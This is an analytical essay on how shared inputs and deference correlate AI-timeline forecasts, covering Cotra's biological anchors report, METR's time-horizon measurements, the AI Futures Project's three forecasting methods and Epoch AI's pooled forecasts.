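The shared error also seems to change over time. In Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025, the median was close to the actual result on most tests. An analyst who estimated ρ from the 2022 tournament would therefore expect a larger shared error than one who used the 2025 forecasts.

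Estimating ρ from group results also requires knowing how far individual forecasts differed. A rough estimate is the average squared error of the group's mean forecast, divided by the sum of that error and the variance of the individual forecasts. If a large group's mean forecast is typically off by 20 percentage points, and its members' forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 points around that mean, ρ is about 0.5. If the standard deviation is 40 points, ρ is about 0.2. This estimate counts shared bias as correlation.

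Even a precise estimate of the correlation from forecasts of test scores might not apply to forecasts of AGI. A forecaster has to predict how fast AI will improve and also judge how much improvement AGI requires. Two people can agree about next year's test scores and disagree by decades about AGI, and short-term questions don't measure errors in the second judgement. Suppose the errors in the two judgements are unrelated, and the correlation between forecasters' errors is 0.8 for the rate of progress and 0.1 for the distance to AGI. If the rate of progress accounts for 30% of the variance in everyone's AGI error, the overall ρ is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.31. If it accounts for 70%, ρ is 0.59. The correlation could just as well be higher for the distance to AGI, for instance if most forecasters took their idea of what AGI requires from one report.

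## Biological anchors as a shared source of timeline forecasts

If many forecasters took their idea of what AGI requires from one report, it was most likely *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), by Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The report used the human brain and its evolution to estimate how much computation transformative AI would need. It defines AI as transformative if using it wherever it is profitable would make the world economy grow by 20–30% a year. Its median estimate of when a developer could afford the necessary computation was about 2052.

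### From brains to a date

Cotra measures the computation used to train an AI system in floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that a computer performs. Cotra starts from an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and guesses that a transformative system would need about ten times as many, to allow for the quality of AI designs in 2020. A neural network that runs at that rate would have roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Cotra assumes that a network with ten times the parameters needs about six times as many training examples.

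The computation needed for training also depends on how much experience each example takes, which Cotra calls the horizon length. A system learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost immediately, while one learning to run a research project might need months of simulated work before anyone could score the result. Cotra considered horizons from one second to several years plausible and named horizon length as the biggest source of uncertainty. The median requirement ranges from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations, depending on the horizon.

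Three other estimates don't assume a typical brain-sized network. Cotra gave each hypothesis a weight and combined them into one probability distribution:

| Hypothesis | What sets the amount of computation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | What a brain performs while a person grows up | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback in seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
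| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback in hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback in months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | What animals' nervous systems performed over evolutionary history | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | 10% |

Four of the seven hypotheses, with 75% of the weight, use the same figure for how many operations a second the system would perform, so the seven are not independent estimates. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the high and low anchors roughly cancel, and keeping only the hypothesis of a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast date.

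Cotra also lowered the probability that transformative AI would need very little computation to train. If 10²³ operations were enough, about the number used to train the game-playing system AlphaStar, some company would probably have built transformative AI already.

The second half of the calculation estimates how much computation a developer could afford each year. Epoch AI explains in a visual guide to the report that the approach treats computation as a key bottleneck, which gives forecasters something concrete to measure. Cotra projected three trends: how much a developer would spend on one training run, how many operations a dollar would buy, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the operations needed. According to *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, projected spending starts at $1 billion in 2025, doubles every two years until 2040, and then slows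 towards a cap of 1% of GDP. Together, the three trends give the growth of effective compute, which is computation adjusted for better algorithms.

Transformative AI becomes affordable when effective compute reaches the requirement. The requirement is a probability distribution, so the date is too. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review of the report, gives the results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 and didn't treat it as firm. Simon and Vasco, in *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky’s AI timelines*, list the alternatives that Cotra considered defensible, with medians from 2040 to 2090 and probabilities from 2% to 45% by 2036.

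### The report's descendants

More than 150 later posts and comments, the most recent from July 2026, link to *Draft report on AI timelines*, the 2020 post in which Cotra asked for comments. Some of these are duplicates and others are criticisms, so the number shows how widely people discussed the report rather than how many adopted its dates. One reader replied that everyone should derive their timelines from variations on Cotra's model, and that averaging its date with dates from other methods was a mistake. That may be good advice for one person with no better model, but if everyone followed it, no forecasts from other methods would remain to offset the model's errors.

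Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved her median forecast from 2050 to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050.

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published an extension that took its training requirement mostly from Cotra's report. Cotra's calculation had left out the possibility that AI would speed up AI research before becoming transformative. Davidson's summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, explains that counting the work of these earlier systems shortens timelines. His best guess, according to Open Philanthropy's abstract, was that training AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI able to do a fifth of them. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that the extension moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

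Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, summarized the report for lay readers in *Forecasting transformative AI* and called it the most informative forecast of transformative AI. Karnofsky then gave a personal forecast in *AI Timelines* (2021) of a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. This forecast draws on nine pieces of research, six of which Simon and Vasco count as Open Philanthropy's own.

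Karnofsky didn't say how much weight each piece received. Simon and Vasco tried one rule on the three that gave numerical dates, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. Cotra's report got 65%, a survey of AI researchers 30% and Davidson's earlier semi-informative priors 5%. This rule is best when errors are independent and the stated variances are right, but it gives overconfident forecasts more weight. Marius Hobbhahn, who reviewed Cotra's report, thought it was overconfident because it used single numbers for uncertain trends.

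The organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament reran the model with the superforecasters' median predictions for some of its inputs, but kept Cotra's distribution for the training requirement. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, this gave about a 20% chance by 2050, compared with Cotra's 46%, and a median of about 2080.

That result is partly Cotra's, even though it looks like a second opinion from a separate group. The tournament's organisers warn that it doesn't represent the superforecasters' own view. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When the organisers asked superforecasters directly, the median answer was 3.8%. The direct question defined transformative AI by economic growth above 15% in a year, which explains some of the gap, but much of it probably comes from parts of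 the model that the superforecasters didn't choose.

### Whom forecasters defer to

In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites that host much of the debate about AI timelines, answered a survey about whom they deferred to most, second most and third most. Respondents could answer "myself" if they relied on their own view. Cotra and "myself" each came up at least twice as often as any other answer.

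The next four names were Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Karnofsky. Karnofsky used the report, and Christiano, an AI researcher, was one of the two advisers whose discussions with Cotra led to it. The other was Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. Cotra stresses that the conclusions are not the advisers' own, but the survey's organisers put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the report into a single cluster because they thought these views depended on similar assumptions.

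The survey is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Anyone could answer it, so the respondents may not represent even the users of those two websites. Respondents ranked people without saying how much each had influenced their forecast. Those who deferred to Cotra in October 2022 may have adopted her new median of 2040 rather than the report's date.

It is also unclear what respondents meant by their own view. One LessWrong user, who couldn't remember which answer they had given, later wrote that what they had called an independent view was mostly other people's forecasts and the mood around them. Another reader suspected that some respondents were embarrassed to admit they had no view of their own. If so, respondents deferred more than their answers suggest, though not necessarily to Cotra.

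### How one parameter travels

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her estimate of that progress came mainly from a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image-recognition systems dating from 2012 to 2019, stopping each when it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 system. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

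Cotra then assumed slower progress, with a halving time of about two and a half years, because researchers could work directly on a narrow image test but nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative task. Cotra said there was "massive room for judgment" in this adjustment and expected many readers to change it.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses Epoch AI's later measurements, which show algorithms becoming about three times as efficient each year, a halving time of about eight months. The paper's rate was therefore half the actual rate, and Cotra's adjustment nearly halved it again. The essay attributes the paper's low figure to its choice of task, which was matching AlexNet. Researchers had already found most of the easy efficiency gains on that task, while the most advanced systems still had much more room to improve.

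According to the same essay, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, and it actually grew about 10.7-fold. The essay gives the same 3.6-fold figure for the actual growth of physical computation, so the expected figure may be an error. A 2025 recalculation of Davidson's model puts expected growth at about 2.5-fold and actual growth at about 12-fold. Both sources show much faster growth than the forecasts assumed.

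A simplified calculation shows what this does to people who use the same growth rate but disagree about everything else. Suppose that three forecasters in 2020 think effective compute must grow by a factor of 10⁸, 10¹² or 10¹⁶ before AGI arrives, and that growth is constant:

| Required growth | Date at 2.5-fold a year | Date at 3.6-fold | Date at 10.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 2040 | 2034 | 2028 |
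| 10¹² | 2050 | 2042 | 2032 |
| 10¹⁶ | 2060 | 2049 | 2036 |

The three use the same growth rate, so if growth is really 10.7-fold, every one of their waits is 2.6 times too long. They could still easily be mistaken for independent forecasts, because they disagree enormously about what AGI requires and their dates in the first column span twenty years. The spread of their waits on a logarithmic scale doesn't reveal the error either, because multiplying every wait by the same factor leaves that spread unchanged.

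Correcting the growth rate accounts for only part of the change in the forecasts. In the 2025 recalculation, faster growth alone moved the date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. Reaching 2030 or earlier also required cutting the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² operations, which the author did after judging that the AI systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the move to 2030 to the growth figures alone, which overstates their importance.

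The growth rate was wrong, but nobody can yet say how many years off the report's date was. One forecaster has argued that a median of about 2050 is still reasonable for AI that makes the economy grow by 20–30% a year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* treats the report as a forecast of AGI, which is a less demanding standard, and describes a date in the 2050s as no longer plausible.

Revising a forecast doesn't necessarily remove an inherited error. Cotra's 2022 update moved the median ten years earlier. A reader later counted about five reasons for the change, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress. Another reader, commenting on the update, asked whether Cotra still assumed that efficiency doubled every two and a half years, since newer data suggested about one year. Davidson's extension also assumed slow algorithmic progress, although it changed much else in the model.

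Because Cotra had published her reasoning, critics could find its weak point, the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Hobbhahn, with two more years of data, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than the report assumed. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed that the assumed rate rested on a single paper about image recognition. Forecasters who read these criticisms could correct their own dates, but someone who had only heard the date 2050 from a colleague would not have known to do so.

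### The arithmetic of a shared anchor

Suppose that each forecaster starts from the same published date, the anchor, and moves part of the way towards their own view:

forecast = λ × anchor + (1 − λ) × own view

Here λ (lambda) is the weight on the anchor, from 0 for someone who ignores it to 1 for someone who copies it. Suppose also that the anchor and every forecaster's own view are unbiased and have independent errors, each with a variance of 1.

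A forecaster's error is then λ times the anchor's error plus (1 − λ) times their own, so its variance is λ² + (1 − λ)². Two forecasters have only the anchor's error in common, so the covariance of their errors is λ². The correlation between their errors is therefore

ρ = λ² / (λ² + (1 − λ)²)

The ceiling on the effective number, 1/ρ, is then 1 + ((1 − λ)/λ)², and the average of n forecasts has a variance of λ² + (1 − λ)²/n. For 100 forecasters:

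| Weight on the anchor (λ) | Variance of one forecast | ρ | Ceiling on the effective number | Variance of the average of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | None | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 82 | 0.018 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.068 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.56 |

At λ = 0.5, each forecaster's error variance is half what it would be without the anchor. This weight minimizes each person's error variance because the anchor and their own view are equally reliable. Yet the average of all 100 forecasts has 25 times the variance it would have if everyone had ignored the anchor. If a forecaster's typical error without the anchor is ten years, using it reduces that error to about seven years but increases the typical error of the average forecast from one year to five.

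The best weighting for each forecaster differs from the best weighting for the group. A forecaster working alone has two sources, the anchor and their own view, and should give each half the weight. The group has 101 sources, the anchor and a hundred separate views, and should give the anchor a weight of only 1/101. Averaging the individual forecasts still gives the anchor half the weight, so the average suffers even if every forecaster reasons well.

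An unusually accurate anchor could make up for this. With λ = 0.5 and 100 forecasters, the average improves only if the anchor's error variance is less than 3% of an individual forecaster's. If forecasters typically err by ten years, the anchor's typical error would have to be under two years.

The calculation understates the anchor's value because it assumes that forecasters would otherwise be independent. Suppose instead that their own views have an error correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they all read the same news. The average of 100 own views then has a variance of 0.505. If everyone gives half the weight to an anchor whose error is unrelated to those views, the variance of the average falls to 0.376. The anchor improves the average even though the effective number drops from 2.0 to 1.3. With equally reliable sources and λ = 0.5, such an anchor helps the group if the average of the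 forecasters' own views has more than a third of the variance of a single view.

Cotra's report may well have helped in this way, because few people before 2020 had tried to calculate a date from computing trends in such detail, so its errors probably differed from those of ordinary opinion. One participant in the debate found that the report lengthened their own timelines by showing that some arguments for early dates were weaker than they had thought. They guessed that it shortened other people's timelines.

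### Forecasters who rejected, changed or never read the report

Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, rejected the method outright. He didn't trust the biological comparisons, and he expected someone to discover a different way of building AI that would make the calculation irrelevant. He argued that if the existing approach would produce AGI only in the 2050s, people working hard on alternatives would probably find a faster one first. No alternative has replaced the existing approach so far. He expected AGI earlier than Cotra did, but offered few numbers. His forecast didn't depend on Cotra's growth rate, so the people who named him in the deference survey were drawing on a different source.

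In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Karnofsky answered that the report was a tool for informing timelines rather than a complete forecast, and many readers used it as a tool. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* (2022) accepts much of the framework but disagrees with several inputs. Another forecaster recalled adjusting each parameter in Cotra's spreadsheet and getting a median of about 2030.

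These people share less error with Cotra than their use of the same spreadsheet suggests, though how much less depends on how they chose their inputs. A critic objected that because the model can produce either 2030 or 2050, people may pick a date they find plausible and then look for parameters that yield it. The forecaster replied that working with the model had instead changed their intuitions. If the critic was right, the report contributed very little to the date, and λ was close to zero. The date still contains errors from the parts of the model the forecaster did not change if the forecaster's account is correct.

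Most AI researchers who answer surveys may never have read Cotra's report, and some answered before it existed. Three surveys published between 2017 and 2019 gave medians from 2060 to 2068 for human-level machine intelligence. The report can't have caused errors in these forecasts, but they could still share an error with it if Cotra and the researchers held some of the same mistaken beliefs about how fast AI would improve.

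The effect on an average depends on how many forecasters use the anchor. If 5 of the 100 forecasters give it half the weight in their forecasts and the rest ignore it, the variance of the average is 0.0103, barely above the 0.01 without an anchor. If 30 do, the variance is 0.030, three times as large as without an anchor. The average from a survey of thousands of researchers may therefore contain very little of Cotra's error, while the average from a dozen specialists who have all worked with the report could contain much of it.

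## Agreement between forecasting models that share inputs

Forecasters can avoid relying on one report by calculating a date in several ways and checking whether the answers match. The AI Futures Project did this with three methods in August 2026. The dates were close together, and the group became somewhat more confident in them. Whether the agreement justified that added confidence depends on which mistakes would have affected all three methods at once.

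### When a second method adds support

Philosophers of science call a result robust if several different methods lead to it. A well-known example is Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin calculated it from the motion of tiny grains in water, from radioactivity and from other phenomena, and the results roughly matched. A mistake about the grains would not have affected the figure from radioactivity, so the match was hard to explain unless molecules were real.

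A second method adds support only so far as it could have failed to agree when the first was wrong. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that one method's date is about right, and that a second method would give a similar date 80% of the time if so. The value of their agreement then depends on how often the second method would also match a wrong date:

| Chance of agreeing with a wrong date | Chance that the date is right, once the methods agree |
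|---|---|
| 10% | 89% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 80% | 50% |

In the last row, the methods agree just as often when the date is wrong, so their agreement is no evidence that the date is right. The same pair of methods can belong in different rows for different errors. If both use the same forecast of computer spending, their agreement doesn't protect against an error in that forecast, but it may still protect well against a flawed benchmark that only one of them uses.

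Climate scientists face this problem because research centres share parts of their models. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) warns that treating such models as independent gives some groups of models too much weight. In *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (2021), 13 selected models gave a 72% chance of more than 2°C of warming under a middling emissions scenario, while all 24 available models gave 85%. Some of the added models were variants of the selected ones, but others were not, so double counting may explain only part of the difference. *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty* (Jewson and Hawkins, 2009) argues that the spread of a leading set of climate models probably understates the real uncertainty, because the models share defects.

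### METR's time horizon as an anchor

Cotra's biological anchors report was once the common starting point for specialists. The nearest equivalent now is METR's series of time horizon measurements, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An AI system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the system completes with a 50% success rate.

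*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a time horizon. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI system on each task six times and fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures task difficulty by how long people take, and AI systems usually finish the same tasks several times faster.

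The curve has two fitted numbers, the 50% horizon h and a steepness β. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the horizon for any success rate p is

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

If the 50% horizon h is 10 hours and the fitted curve's slope β is 1, the 80% horizon is 2.5 hours. If β is 0.5, it is about 38 minutes. METR publishes both horizons, and their trends are very similar, but this is only weak confirmation because both come from the same curve fitted to the same results.

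Forecasters rely heavily on METR's time-horizon series. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project built its original model on the series and called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) revised his timelines partly because the horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 210 days historically. *METR Time Horizons* says the series, growing about tenfold a year, suggests a median of three years to AGI.

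The forecast Cotra made in January 2026 also started from the long-run trend, and by March it looked too low. The trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, which she raised to 24 hours for her median forecast. METR soon estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) then guessed that the horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year. Anyone else who had extended the long-run trend would have been too low for the same reason.

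Cotra has also written that she now defers heavily on timelines to Greenblatt and to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, Greenblatt's organisation. She said they understand the important arguments about as deeply as she does and have much more hands-on experience with the best AI systems. She now works at METR. Forecasters who still defer to her, as many did in 2022, may be following METR and Redwood without knowing it.

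### What the measure may get wrong

Estimates of individual horizons are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve many of the longest tasks and METR had few harder ones. METR later labelled measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks. It also found a mistake in its curve fitting, which it corrected in March 2026. Every forecast that used the published horizons before then was affected by the mistake.

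The growth rate seems much more secure than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, using different treatments of the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% under every treatment, whereas a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If the horizon doubles every four months, an error of that size shifts the date of reaching any given horizon by about five months.

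A steady past growth rate is less useful for forecasting if equal multiples of task length don't make tasks harder for AI by equal amounts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Cotra doubts that the concept of a time horizon works for very long tasks, since a team can usually split a year-long project into pieces that take a few weeks each.

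Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of task. In a note for METR, one of the original paper's main authors reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts longer horizons, of years to decades by the end of 2026, on programming tasks whose results are easy to check.

The most damaging comparison is in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would delay a forecast by about five doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolated one between June and October. Slower growth would lengthen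 the delay with each further doubling the forecast requires. The comparison has its own weakness, because Naam estimated the METR horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks.

METR has tried to cover messier work. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, AI models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

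Even with a perfect measurement, a forecaster would still have to guess how the trend continues. According to the note for METR, the AI Futures Project's model has a parameter for how quickly successive doublings get easier, and changing it can move the predicted date of automated coding from 2028 to 2050. The data barely constrain the parameter, so the project had good reason to look for other methods.

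### The AI Futures Project's three methods

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They used three methods to estimate how much effective compute this would take:

| Method | Data | What the forecaster has to guess |
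|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | METR's test results | Which horizon amounts to an Automated Coder, and how the trend bends |
| Coding uplift | Surveys and studies of how much AI speeds up programmers | Today's speed-up and how fast it is growing |
| Revenue | The leading AI company's annual revenue | How much revenue a company would have when it first builds an Automated Coder |

The group's simplified version of the uplift method subtracts one from the speed-up, so that no speed-up counts as zero, and assumes that the result doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2, the doubling time at five months and the speed-up for an Automated Coder at 20. The result must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

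Kokotajlo wrote that the three methods had given basically the same answer "independently", and became slightly more confident as a result. The methods use different data. A badly designed METR task has no effect on a company's accounts, and employees who exaggerate how much AI helps them don't change a benchmark score. The agreement is therefore fair evidence that none of these sources is wildly misleading about how good AI is at coding today.

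Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* shows progress speeding up after 2023 on METR's time horizon, the ECI and an index of mathematics tests. A flaw in METR's programming tasks couldn't have affected the mathematics tests, so the agreement between the three measures makes a real acceleration more likely, though it doesn't show how long the acceleration will last.

The three methods have much more in common once they turn to the future. Each one yields a required level of effective compute, and the same model then calculates when AI will reach it. Suppose, with invented thresholds, that the methods require ECI scores of 183.5, 186 and 188.5. The August model puts the current score at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year:

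| Required score | Date at 15 points a year | Date if growth slows to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 183.5 | February 2028 | November 2028 |
| 186 | April 2028 | February 2029 |
| 188.5 | June 2028 | May 2029 |

The three dates in the first column lie within four months of each other. If growth slows, all three are nine to eleven months too early, and the forecaster could not have known this from their agreement. Brendan Halstead noted that the model's input series were rough and that nobody had updated them since December. He expected AI spending to be higher than in those series, which would make all three dates too late.

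The same person also chose the parameters for all three methods. Kokotajlo reported that he guessed the values before calculating the dates, rather than tuning the values to make the dates agree. But the authors admit in a footnote that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing values, but Eli Lifland had seen the output of the simplified uplift model before he set his own uplift parameters.

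Kokotajlo's evidence for the current speed-up varied enough to leave room for such a bias. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low, while an Anthropic staff survey averaged 4. With his other two values unchanged, a speed-up of 1.2 gives a date of May 2029 and a speed-up of 4 gives September 2027. Kokotajlo also partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt on the doubling time, which moved his date from November 2027 to May 2028. This made his forecast depend partly on the judgement of Greenblatt, who also updates on METR's horizons.

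Forecasts seem to vary more between authors than between methods. The authors' overall medians for an Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Some of this gap comes from adjustments they made outside the model. Still, they ended up more than two years apart with the same model and data, which suggests that the close agreement among Kokotajlo's own forecasts partly reflects his own judgment.

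He mentioned another sign of convergence, which comes from comparing actual progress with *AI 2027*, the group's earlier month-by-month scenario of how AI might advance. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that quantitative progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. Stretching the scenario's timetable to match gives an Automated Coder in mid-2027. The pace in this calculation comes from real data, but the amount of progress still needed comes from the scenario, which Kokotajlo and Lifland helped write. If they misjudged in 2025 how much progress automated coding requires, the stretched timetable contains the same error.

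### How much the agreement adds

All three methods in the August update depend on the model that the group rebuilt in December 2025, so they could share its errors. The rebuild gives a rough idea of how large a shared error could be. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), it moved the forecast date for full coding automation about three to five years later. Much of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated.

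Suppose the shared parts typically contribute an error of three years, and each method adds a separate error of two years. The correlation between the methods' errors is then 0.69, and the three methods are equivalent to 1.3 independent ones. One method alone would typically be off by 3.6 years, and the average of all three by 3.2. Close agreement is a reason to think the separate errors are smaller than two years, but even if they were zero, the average would typically be off by three years. If the shared error were only one year, the three methods would be equivalent to 2.1 independent ones, and averaging them would reduce the typical error from 2.2 years to 1.5.

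The first set of numbers seems closer to the truth, so the agreement justifies a small increase in confidence, which is roughly what Kokotajlo gave it. The word "independently" is harder to defend, because readers who took it literally would count three confirmations when there was little more than one. His co-authors trusted the model less than he did. Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, and Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unnoticed mistakes.

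Within three months, a new estimate cast doubt on a part of the model that all the methods shared. Lifland and colleagues calculated in November that METR's report on Anthropic implied that AI was already making AI progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's version, which combined all three methods and was the most aggressive of the authors' versions, the probability of a speed-up that large by then was less than 4%. If that part of the model was wrong, it made the forecasts too late.

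The model may have been right and the new estimate wrong. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't check the new estimate, which moved many forecasts (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*).

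The November update again listed several methods with similar results, most putting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and one in mid-2028. The overlap in their inputs is easier to see here. One method keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate of the speed-up, and another extends a graph that Anthropic published about its own automation. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to another shared assumption, that AI which surpasses human AI researchers will soon surpass experts in nearly everything else. METR's report contains no evidence for or against that step, so agreement among forecasts that all assume it doesn't support it.

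### Tests that could separate the methods

One easy test is to vary the shared inputs. The AI Futures Project could run all three methods with several projections of computing power, and with its older assumptions about how AI speeds up research. If the three dates shift by years but stay close together, their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

Another option is to give each method to a different team. One team would choose the time-horizon parameters, another the uplift parameters and another the revenue parameters, and each would record its choices before anyone calculated a date. This would remove the effect of one person's expectations, provided the teams didn't already share them. The choice of methods is less suspect, since a comment under the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had proposed both uplift and revenue months before the August results.

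Running the methods on old data would also help. If all three agree on 2028 now but would have agreed on 2032 using only what was known at the end of 2024, at least one of those shared forecasts is wrong by at least two years. The analyst would have to choose the old parameter values without using later knowledge, which is difficult for anyone who has followed AI since.

The best evidence would come from comparing predictions made now with later results. Each method implies a figure for the coming year: a time horizon, a speed-up for programmers, or a company's revenue. If the prediction errors are in unrelated directions, the three series contain more separate information than their common model suggests. If the results are all higher or all lower than predicted, the methods share an error about the pace of progress. This comparison would not test the forecasters' guesses about what time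 horizon, speed-up or revenue amounts to an Automated Coder, and those guesses could all be wrong in the same direction.

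## How much information surveys and community medians contain

When one person runs three methods, that person's guesses can make the results agree. An analyst can avoid this by pooling forecasts from different people. In January 2023, Epoch AI combined five judgement-based forecasts, from just over a thousand people in all, into a median arrival date of 2045. Its review describes where each forecast came from, so readers can trace who drew on whom.

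### Epoch AI's pool of five forecasts

| Forecast | Forecasters | Median | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey (2022) | 738 | 2059 | 0.08 |
| Metaculus (October 2022) | 314 | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Samotsvety | 8 | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 1 | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 1 | 2060 | 0.12 |

Cotra's forecast came from her biological anchors model. Karnofsky also used that model, along with a survey of AI researchers. Samotsvety is a forecasting team whose members have strong records on Metaculus and in forecasting contests, so some of them may have contributed to both the Samotsvety and Metaculus figures. The team had recently moved its date earlier. Epoch AI attributes much of this change to a shift from outside-view models, which rely on historical base rates, to inside-view models, which use details such as computing trends. Epoch AI's staff found Cotra's inside-view model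 the most convincing.

One reader of the review objected that the forecasts influence one another. The reader said that Karnofsky and Cotra had influenced each other through conversation, and that Metaculus and Samotsvety had already taken the models into account, especially Cotra's. The reader considered this a severe echo chamber, so they gave much more weight to outside-view models. The objection applies least to the AI Impacts survey, since most of its respondents had probably never read Cotra's report. The survey also got the smallest weight.

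The formula for unequal weights shows how much these links could matter. The squared weights add up to 0.263, so the pool is equivalent to 3.8 independent forecasts if the errors are uncorrelated, 1.6 if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, and 1.2 if the correlation is 0.8. If each forecast is typically off by ten years, the pooled date is typically off by 5.1, 7.9 or 9.2 years in these three cases. The correlations are assumed, because nobody has measured them for the five forecasts. The results are also approximate, because Epoch AI averaged the odds of arrival by each year rather than the dates.

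Metaculus and Samotsvety together have 63% of the pool's weight. If those two made exactly the same error and the other three were independent, the pool would be equivalent to 2.2 independent forecasts. If only Cotra and Karnofsky made the same error, it would be equivalent to 3.3. The connection between Cotra and Karnofsky is better documented, but an analyst would gain more from finding out how far Samotsvety and Metaculus overlap.

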